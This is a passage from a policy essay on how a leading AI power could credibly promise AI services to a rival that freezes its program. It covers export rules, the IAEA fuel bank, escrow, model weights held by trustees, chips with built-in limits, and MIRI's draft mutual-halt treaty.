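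China's caution about relying on foreign chips suggests it would also be wary of an offer of remote access to models that run abroad. It would have even more reason for caution, because the supplier could cut off remote access much faster than a supply of chips.

Chinese companies have been less cautious than their government. In the mid-2020s they rented time on advanced American chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, which their lawyers thought was legal. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). When BIS restricted the practice in November 2026, it also claimed that a 2023 rule had already banned it, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence,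 according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The new rule also hurt the two sides very unequally. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The bank Jefferies forecast that it might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. But Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, the United States could cut China off at almost no cost to its largest chip company.

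There are other explanations for Beijing's restraint. China has wanted its own chip industry for decades, and keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers. Limiting imports may also have been a bargaining tactic. And the Americans did not make a binding offer that China could have tested. Still, the restraint fits a point Hirschman made in a 1978 essay criticising his own book. He wrote that he had overlooked how hard a dependent country will work to escape its dependence, since the relationship matters far more to it than to its larger partner.

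### Who has lost access, and why

Foreign users have also lost access to American cloud and AI services, and to a closely related satellite service, for very different reasons.

| When | Who lost what | Cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ukrainian users lost satellite images that the company Maxar supplied through a US government program | The Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia | Access returned within days, after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire |
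| By May 2025 | Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account | American sanctions on Khan | He moved to a Swiss provider; Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself |
| July 2025 | Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services | Microsoft's reading of new European sanctions | Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week |
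| September 2025 | An Israeli military unit lost some Microsoft cloud storage and AI services | Press reports that it was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls, which broke Microsoft's terms | The unit had reportedly begun moving its data elsewhere |
| September 2025 | Companies with majority Chinese ownership lost permission to use Anthropic's models, wherever they were based | Anthropic's own policy, which it justified on security grounds | Chinese developers continued to use the models through false accounts, according to Anthropic |
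| November 2026 | Chinese companies faced losing large amounts of rented computing power abroad | The new American export rule | Data centers began seeking licences or turning such customers away |

A coerced target fears that a government will withdraw a service to extract a concession, and only the Ukrainian case closely resembles that. The cutoff was brief, but Ukraine was at war and could not wait long. In the other cases, companies were obeying sanctions or enforcing their own policies. Nayara's case is the oddest, because an American company stopped serving an Indian one over European sanctions.

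A promise from the coercer's president would cover only some of these causes. Suppose there are four independent causes: presidential pressure, new legislation, a court or sanctions order, and a decision by the company. If each has a 3% chance of interrupting the service in any year, the chance of at least one interruption in ten years is about 70%. Most interruptions might last a week, as Nayara's did, but the target would have to plan for the possibility of a longer one.

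The customers in these cases could also usually switch providers. A prosecutor can find another email provider in an afternoon, but a country that had stopped building advanced models, under an agreement that also stopped others from selling them, would have no comparable supplier.

### When dependence keeps the peace

Many scholars think economic dependence makes conflict less likely because it gives both sides something to lose. Farrell and Newman describe this view before disputing it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Nye also argued that states with entangled economies would hesitate to launch cyberattacks that might damage themselves. If American companies earned a large share of their income in China, for example, they would lose customers in a cyberattack that sabotaged China's AI program by crippling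 its data centers.

The H20 sales are a small example of mutual dependence. China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, and in July Lutnick said the United States had agreed to resume H20 sales as part of a deal over magnets. Chinese buyers regained access to the chips partly because China could withhold magnets.

Some weaker countries may also have more bargaining power than they seem to. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could use that position to negotiate for the means to build its own systems as well as access to foreign ones.

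Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues more ambitiously in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that AI supply ties between America and its partners will last, because a country that builds on American chips and models faces switching costs "that persist for decades". American laboratories also depend on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, while the Gulf states contribute energy and money. Fifteen countries, including Israel and Qatar, have joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure these supplies.

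That may reassure a willing partner with its own role in the supply chain, but a coerced rival would read the same sentence as describing a trap. The partners in Fedasiuk's account can each stall the project if the others mistreat them, whereas a target that has closed its laboratories mainly uses what the project produces. Fedasiuk himself warns that treating partners as "vassals" would cause a backlash.

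In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence can calm or inflame a rivalry, depending on how leaders expect trade to develop. If they expect it to continue, dependence gives them a reason to keep the peace, but if they expect their partner to cut them off, it gives them a reason to fight while they are still strong enough.

His theory can be written as a simple formula. Let G be what a state gains if trade continues. Let L be what it loses if trade stops after it has reorganised its economy around it, and p the chance it gives to trade continuing. The expected value of depending on the partner is

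pG − (1 − p)L.

With G = 50 and L = 100, a state values the relationship at 35 if it is 90% confident and at −25 if it is 50% confident, even though it is equally dependent in both cases.

### Japan in 1941

Japan is one of Copeland's main cases. In 1940 it bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. Its leaders had become pessimistic about foreign trade during the 1930s, when America and the European empires raised tariffs. From July 1940 Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and then scrap metal, hoping to limit Japan's war in China.

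In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Some historians think he meant to let some oil through, but officials refused to release the money to pay for it, and the freeze became a complete embargo. Japan had stored less than two years' supply of oil, and its naval commanders argued that every month of waiting made them weaker. In November the Americans made clear that they wanted Japanese troops out of China as well as Indochina, and on 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

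Copeland's critics can reply that Japan brought the embargo on itself. A government willing to give up its conquests could have gone on buying American oil, so ambition may explain both the embargo and the war. Copeland would answer that Japan wanted an empire partly because it did not trust others to keep selling it raw materials. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the Japanese army had many reasons for invading China. But the embargo clearly affected the timing, since it made Japan think it had to decide within months whether to fight a long-standing rival.

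A coercer that supplied AI services would have to use its leverage carefully for the same reason. A target that expects a cut-off might restart its program in secret or seize data centers on its territory. It might also sabotage the coercer's systems while its own were still strong enough to help. The United States did not expect Japan to respond to the embargo by attacking a much richer country, and a coercer might similarly underestimate how far a target with no good options would go.

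The analogy is also limited because no country yet depends on foreign AI models as much as Japan's fleet depended on oil. Losing the service in the first year or two of an agreement would probably leave the target angry and somewhat poorer. The danger that Copeland describes would come later, once the target had rebuilt its economy and perhaps its defences around the service.

### How much dependence would a target accept?

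A target does not have to choose between complete dependence and none. It could use foreign models for part of its work and keep its own for the rest. Let d be the share it moves to the foreign service, from 0 to 1. Suppose the gain rises in proportion to d but the damage from a cut-off rises with its square. The first uses a country moves abroad are ones it could easily replace or do without, while losing everything at once would leave it nothing to fall back on. The expected value is then

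pGd − (1 − p)Ld²,

which is highest when d = pG/(2(1 − p)L), or at 1 if the formula gives a higher number. With G = 50, the best shares are as follows.

| Confidence that access will continue (p) | Best share if L = 100 | Best share if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that even a distrustful target should accept some foreign services. At 30% confidence, it would still move about a tenth of its AI work to them. The numbers also suggest that halving the damage from a cut-off can matter as much as a large increase in trust. At 50% confidence, the target would double its use of the service if it had good reserves or another supplier. The IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver, is meant to limit the damage from a cut-off in this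 way.

The formula treats p as fixed, which overstates the coercer's restraint. Greater dependence makes a threat to cut off the service more powerful and therefore more tempting to use. A cautious target would assume that p falls as d rises and keep its dependence somewhat below the shares in the table.

China would be giving up a working alternative, unlike a country that never had advanced laboratories. It might accept foreign models for education, translation or medical research, where it could return to its own older models if access were interrupted. It would have much less reason to use foreign models for planning military operations, running its electricity grid or defending its networks, because it could lose access in a crisis.

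The target would also want to keep finished models on its own chips, the staff to maintain them, and enough experience to catch up if the agreement collapsed. The coercer should find it easy to accept the old models, since they pose no new danger. The staff would be harder to accept, because engineers who can keep an old model running and replace a lost service within a year could also help restart the program that the coercer wanted to stop.

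## Can the guarantee be made hard to withdraw and safe to give?

The benefits that would best protect a target from a cut-off, such as a working copy of the model and the chips to run it, are the ones a coercer has most reason to keep from a rival. The target will doubt any benefit the coercer can revoke, but a coercer that gives an irrevocable one may be handing over the capability it used sabotage to deny.

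A package can mix the two kinds of benefit. Suppose the promised benefits are worth 60 to a target that sees a 50% chance that the coercer will keep delivering them. The target expects to receive 30. If the coercer hands over a third of the package permanently, the target has a certain 20 and expects another 20 from the remaining 40. The total is now 40, the same as if the coercer had enlarged the original package to 80. The coercer can also choose what to include in the permanent third, for example medicines, money and older models.

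The table compares designs that go further than this.

| Design | Whom the parties must trust | Is the promise more believable? | Target's dependence | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International reserve | The body that runs it and the host country | Somewhat, if the target would qualify for help | Lower while the reserve lasts | Low if it holds only older models |
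| Money in escrow | The holder | Yes, until cheating is worth more than the stake | Unchanged | None |
| Coercer's chips housed abroad | The host country | Yes, and the stake can grow | Unchanged | Some, if the host seizes working chips |
| Weights deposited with trustees | The trustees | Strongly | Much lower | High after release |
| Prepaid computing or income | The companies or banks that hold it | Yes, for whatever the coercer has already paid | Lower for the prepaid period | Depends on what the chips can do |
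| Limits built into chips | The chip designers and inspectors | Yes, if nobody can switch the chips off remotely | Lower | Low while the limits hold |
| Ratified treaty | Later governments | Somewhat | Unchanged | None |
| Freeze in stages | Inspectors | Yes, because each step risks little | Limited, since the target can restart | The target keeps what it has |
| Equal limits on both states | Inspectors and each side's own intelligence | Strongly | Low | Low while limits on research also hold |

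### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, holds 90 metric tons of uranium enriched enough for power reactors but far below weapons grade. That is one full load for a standard 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to Vologodskaya (2026) in *Safety Beyond Doubt*. The IAEA estimates that the uranium could power a large city for three years.

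Al Bayan's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank in Kazakhstan* traces the idea to 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, took it up. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million if governments added $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed to host it in 2015. The agency also negotiated separate transit agreements with Russia and China. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, 13 years after the proposal.

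A government can draw on the bank only as a last resort. Under the IAEA's rules, exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the fuel supply to one of the government's power plants, and the government must have failed to find uranium on the market or from another government. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement and a recent finding that it has diverted no declared material, and it can't have a safeguards dispute before the agency's Board of Governors. The agency's Director General decides whether a request qualifies. If it does, the government pays the full cost of restocking and may use the uranium only for reactor fuel.

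These rules make the bank safe to operate, but they exclude some of the governments that most distrust their suppliers. India would not have qualified during the Tarapur dispute, because it kept several plants closed to inspectors. Iran could not draw on the bank while the Board was considering disputes over its nuclear activities. A coercer with enough allies on the Board might raise a complaint shortly before cutting off supplies.

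The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) that nobody had asked for any of the uranium by August 2024. A reserve may be worth having even if it is never used, but it is hard to tell whether the bank has persuaded any government to forgo enrichment. Al Bayan reports that Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, thinks the bank at least makes governments that want to enrich uranium explain why they would pay for their own plants.

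Uranium keeps for decades, but a model can be out of date within a year, so an AI version of the bank would need regular deposits of newer models as well as chips to run them. It would also have to go from proposal to opening in much less than 13 years.

Several suppliers might protect the target better than a single large reserve. Besides the IAEA's fuel bank, Russia keeps a guaranteed reserve at Angarsk, the United States has its own, and a British-led scheme aims to protect enrichment contracts from interruption. AI companies in three countries could agree to take over one another's customers. If each company had a 20% chance of stopping service in a crisis, and the three decided independently, the chance that all would stop would be 0.8%. But if all three ran American models under American licences, a single order from Washington could stop them together, and the chance would be about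 20% again. To avoid this, companies outside the United States would need their own copies of American models, or the target would have to accept weaker models in a crisis.

### Putting a stake at risk

A third party could instead hold something that the coercer would lose by breaking its promise. Escrow, in which a third party holds assets until agreed conditions are met, has worked between enemies before. To end the Tehran hostage crisis in January 1981, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money became available once Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Algeria could easily see whether the hostages were on the plane, and each side had to act only once, whereas an AI guarantee would have to last for years.

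The holder also has to be independent. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar for Iran to spend on food and medicine. Weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials and Qatar agreed to withhold it. Qatar hosts a large American air base and had little reason to defy Washington on Iran's behalf.

Patell and Guest consider escrow as a way for the United States to promise later restraint. The United States would hand assets to a third party and forfeit them if it threatened a rival's survival. As with any penalty, the stake has to match the gain from cheating, and that gain may keep growing.

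Suppose that this gain starts at 50 and doubles every year because the coercer's lead keeps growing, while the stake stays at 120. After one year the gain is 100, so the coercer would still lose by cheating. After two years it is 200, and the stake no longer deters cheating. To deter it for ten years, the stake would have to reach 51,200. If the gain grew by only 5% a year, the original 120 would be enough for almost 18 years. Either the stake has to grow with the gain, or the deal has to stop the lead from growing.

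Patell and Guest suggest raising the stake as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Even a superintelligence could not produce another original Declaration of Independence, but a government set on conquest might not mind losing the original.

It is also unclear when the coercer should get its stake back. If the agreement sets a date, the coercer can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest propose holding the stake until well after the United States reaches some milestone in AI. This would give rivals time to catch up, but it would be little help to a target that has stopped building advanced models.

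Escrow probably suits the promise to supply benefits better than the promise of later restraint. A coercer would usually gain much less by cutting off a paying customer than by conquering it, so a moderate stake might be enough to deter a cutoff for some years. The parties would still have to agree on who receives a forfeited stake. Either the target or the escrow holder would have a reason to invent a breach if it stood to receive the stake. Destroying the stake would remove that incentive but leave the target without compensation.

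### Chips as hostages

Computing power may be a better stake than money, because the coercer can go on using it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a significant number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could continue indefinitely, so there would be no repayment date to wait for. If the coercer always kept a fifth of its chips abroad, the stake would grow with its computing power.

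The host would have physical access to machines running valuable models, so the coercer would probably keep its best models off them. A host that seized the chips in working order would own a large AI facility. The agreement could allow the host only to cut the power or destroy the chips, but that rule might be impossible to enforce once relations had collapsed. The target would most like to host the chips itself, which would be the worst choice for the coercer because a target that seized them could restart its program on a larger scale than before.

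A coercer strong enough to break the deal might also be strong enough to take its stake back. Patell and Guest accept this but reply that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on the target. The coercer would then have to strike the holder and the target at once, which is harder than striking the target alone. But a stake deters the coercer less if it might recover it. In the escrow example, if the coercer thinks there is only an 80% chance that the holder will act in time, the stake of 120 deters it only as much as a stake of 96 would, and fails within the first year.

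The coercer should therefore deposit more than it could gain by cheating and divide the deposit among several countries. Taking it back would then be risky for any state that still has to worry about its neighbours and trading partners, since invading Switzerland to retrieve chips, for example, would start a second crisis. If AI ever let a state disarm the nuclear powers, as Aschenbrenner expects, escrow would offer little protection.

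### Model weights held by trustees

Software companies sometimes leave their source code with an agent, who gives it to a customer if the company goes out of business. A coercer could similarly deposit a model's weights with a third party, who would release them to the target if the service stopped. If the target had enough chips, it could then run the model itself, so a threat to cut off the service would be much weaker.

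But the trustees would release the weights when relations were at their worst. The target could then cheaply remove the safeguards from the coercer's best model and use it against the coercer.

An older model would be safer. If the trustees always held a model one year behind the current service, a cut-off would set the target back a year. Without the deposit, the target would have to return to whatever it was using when it closed its laboratories, perhaps eight or ten years earlier. The deposit would protect the target best late in the agreement, when it depended most on the service.

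A single trustee might give in to pressure or lose the weights to spies. Cryptographers can reduce both risks by encrypting the model and dividing the key among five trustees, so that any three can unlock it but no two can. If each trustee has a 70% chance of standing up to the coercer and they decide independently, there is an 84% chance that at least three will release their parts, compared with 70% for a single trustee. If each has a 5% chance of losing its part to a thief, the chance that the thief collects at least three is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single trustee. Much of this advantage would disappear if all five trustees were American allies who would give in together.

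A related provision in MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would require anyone training a model above a moderate size to give copies of it to an international technical body on request. But the copies are for monitoring, and the draft does not make them insurance for a state that loses access to someone else's model.

### Paying in advance

A coercer could also provide several years of benefits at once, for example by paying in advance for computing in data centers run by companies in other countries. A later government could not easily recover the money, but it might still be able to stop the service, because the American rule of November 2026 can apply to chips already abroad. A prepaid contract would therefore be safest if it used chips that no American law covered. Those chips would be less powerful, and a target with unrestricted use of them could train models as well as run them.

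Money is easier to put beyond the coercer's control. A share of AI profits paid each year depends on the government in office that year. An endowment invested in several countries would not, but it would be very expensive. At a 4% return, a fund has to hold $250 billion to pay out $10 billion a year. It would have to hold $2.75 trillion to pay out $110 billion a year, which is what a head start of six and a half months might be worth to China.

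No legislature would give a rival that much, and Republicans in Congress objected even to the roughly $50 million a year that America spent on KEDO. But most of a guarantee can be permission to buy rather than a gift. A government that draws on the fuel bank pays for its uranium, and the target could pay ordinary prices for AI services. A reserve can also be cheap. Al Bayan reports that $150 million in donations from Buffett, the United States, the European Union and others was enough to run the fuel bank for 20 years.

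Legislators may resist allowing sales to a rival as strongly as they resist spending money on it. The House passed its bill on remote access even though Chinese customers were paying for the computing they used. Sales that came with verified limits on the rival's program would be easier to defend, because legislators could tell voters what the country was getting in return.

### Limits built into the chips

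The coercer could give the target chips outright if the chips could run approved models but not train new ones. Engineers have proposed hardware that would check what a chip was doing and block forbidden work. The coercer could not easily withdraw chips the target already had, and the target would gain little ability to build a more advanced model. If the hardware worked, this design would come closer than any other to giving both sides what they want.

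The technology isn't ready. In February 2026 Patell and Guest cited its developers' estimate that it might still take "several years". In November 2025 MIRI estimated that the most secure versions would take two to five years, although weaker ones might take only months. It based this on a 2024 study and knew of no significant progress since. MIRI thinks adding the limits to existing chips could take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

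Those estimates assume a state that might cheat secretly but would face serious consequences if caught. A target that openly abandoned the deal could assign its best engineers to remove the limits. The hardware might then delay the target by only a few months, though that could be long enough for the coercer to respond.

The limits also must not provide a way to shut the chips off remotely. If the manufacturer can change a chip's rules remotely, it can probably disable the chip, which is what Chinese regulators feared about the H20. The two governments could hold separate keys, so that neither could tighten or relax the limits alone. The target's engineers would still need to examine the design to rule out a hidden override, and chip companies would be reluctant to share it. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to visit the data centers regularly, as they would under MIRI's draft.

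### Treaties and automatic penalties

A president can usually withdraw a promise that an earlier president made alone, as Trump did with the 2015 Iran deal, which the Senate never approved. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of voting senators, which normally means both parties, so a reversal after the next election is less likely but still possible. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush left it in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Congress can also pass a conflicting law, as it did in the dispute over fuel for Tarapur.

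In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should avoid a preventive attack only if the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive is no greater than the loss from fighting now divided by the loss from being conquered later. If those losses are 20 and 100, the limit is 20%. This suggests that ratification would matter when it brings the chance down from above the limit to within it. A treaty that reduced the chance from 30% to 15% would change the rival's decision, but one that reduced it from 60% to 40% would not.

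An agreement can also make penalties automatic. Under the 2015 deal, a party could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest treat this "snapback" as a precedent for punishment that needs no further decision. Britain, France and Germany used it against Iran in 2025. But the United States faced no equivalent penalty when it left the deal in 2018, and Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too.

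An AI agreement could include a penalty for cutting off the service. If an independent monitor confirmed that the service had been down for 60 days without good reason, the trustees would release the older model and the limits on the target would lapse. A penalty this serious needs a trigger that neither side can fake. An outage is fairly easy to confirm, but a deliberately weakened model would be much harder to detect.

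### Freezing the program without dismantling it

The target has its own way to punish a broken promise, which is to restart its program. Analysts call the ability to do this quickly latency. A target that keeps its chips and engineers but stops its most dangerous work has some protection from the day it signs. The two governments could then exchange small steps that either can reverse:

1. The coercer suspends its sabotage, and the target declares its largest data centers.
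2. The target stops its most advanced training runs. Once inspectors confirm this, the coercer opens its models to the target's hospitals and universities.
3. After six months of compliance, the coercer opens the service to everyone in the country and deposits an older model with trustees.
4. From then on, each month of the freeze earns another month of access.

If the coercer delivers benefits worth 100 in ten equal parts, the other side loses about 10 if the coercer breaks its promise at any one step. The steps have to be short. The Agreed Framework with North Korea left its largest benefit, the reactors, until last, and they fell years behind schedule. The instalments should also continue indefinitely, because the coercer would have less reason to behave well after a final one.

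The freeze has to be deep enough for the coercer and shallow enough for the target. Let L be the time the target needs to restart and complete the work the coercer fears. The coercer needs time D to detect a restart and R to respond. If the coercer breaks its promise instead, let W be the time it needs to gain a lead that the target can no longer overcome. Both sides are reasonably safe if

D + R < L < W.

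If detection takes one month, a response takes three, and an unbeatable lead takes a year, then a target that needs six months to restart satisfies both conditions. But that restart time is unlikely to stay at six months. Engineers leave, chips age, and the coercer's models improve, so after five years the target might need two years to catch up. A coercer that wants its promise to remain believable would have to either let the target keep training staff and doing safer research, or stop advancing its own models.

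MIRI accepts a similar compromise, acknowledging that leaving data centers intact shortens the time a country would need to break out of its agreement. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but MIRI chose to preserve the uses of existing AI.

The target could also leave its most dangerous assets with a third country. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium. Specialists told Al Bayan that the fuel bank had no legal authority to take highly enriched material, and that doing so would require a separate agreement and new facilities. Iran has also refused to send its uranium abroad. An AI target might similarly refuse to store its best model in another country, especially if the coercer kept its own models at home.

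Paying a state to freeze its program may encourage others to start one. In an invented example, a state without advanced AI could spend 30 on a program it does not want. It expects sabotage to do 20 in damage and sees a 50% chance of being offered a deal to stop. If the offer is worth 80, the state loses 10 on average by starting the program. If the offer is worth 120, it gains 10. The threat of sabotage discourages this kind of extortion, but a large enough offer still makes it profitable.

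The best protection is to offer access to any state that accepts the limits, including those that never had a program. In the example, a state that can get 80 by promising not to start a program has no reason to spend 30 on one first. A target with working laboratories gives up more and will probably demand more. The coercer could reserve the extra benefits for programs that existed when it announced the offer, and base the amount on each program's size on that date.

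A target might also restart its program and demand new benefits for freezing it again. North Korea agreed to shut down its Yongbyon nuclear site in exchange for fuel oil in 1994 and again in 2007, and in 2009 US defense secretary Robert Gates said he was tired of "buying the same horse twice". Monthly benefits reduce this problem because the coercer provides them only while the freeze lasts, but the target could still restart and demand more.

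### When both powers accept the limits

Because MIRI's draft puts the United States and China under the same restrictions, it largely avoids the problem of benefits that can be withdrawn.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
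| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The United States and China would initially make up the agreement's executive council, and each could veto its decisions.

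Under a mutual halt, neither country would have to rely on the other for AI services. If the agreement collapsed, each would still have its own chips, models and engineers, and would restart from roughly where it stopped. The gain from cheating also wouldn't double every year, so a fixed escrow might stay large enough to deter it for much longer.

Under the draft, China would keep its existing AI and the United States wouldn't have to share its models. The gap between them would remain, which leaves room for a benefit-sharing guarantee in the agreement. If American models had stopped improving, access to the best one would close the gap, and a copy held by trustees would not go out of date. The copy would still be dangerous if the model could already help with serious cyberattacks or AI research.

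The limits would not be enough by themselves. MIRI cites evidence that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, barely enough to require approval. MIRI therefore also proposes restricting AI research, which inspectors would check partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Knowing what a few thousand scientists are thinking about is much harder than counting chips. MIRI also warns that if existing models could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train new ones.

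The draft still relies on pressuring other countries. Its coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, threaten holdouts with sanctions, and disrupt any project that approached superintelligence. Those countries' benefits would again depend on stronger states keeping their word.

MIRI admits that its plan would give up America's lead and some valuable uses of more advanced AI, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. A coercer that is ahead usually wants to continue its own program while its rival stops. Stopping too could reassure the rival, so a coercer that insists on continuing will need a substitute, such as escrow or trustees.
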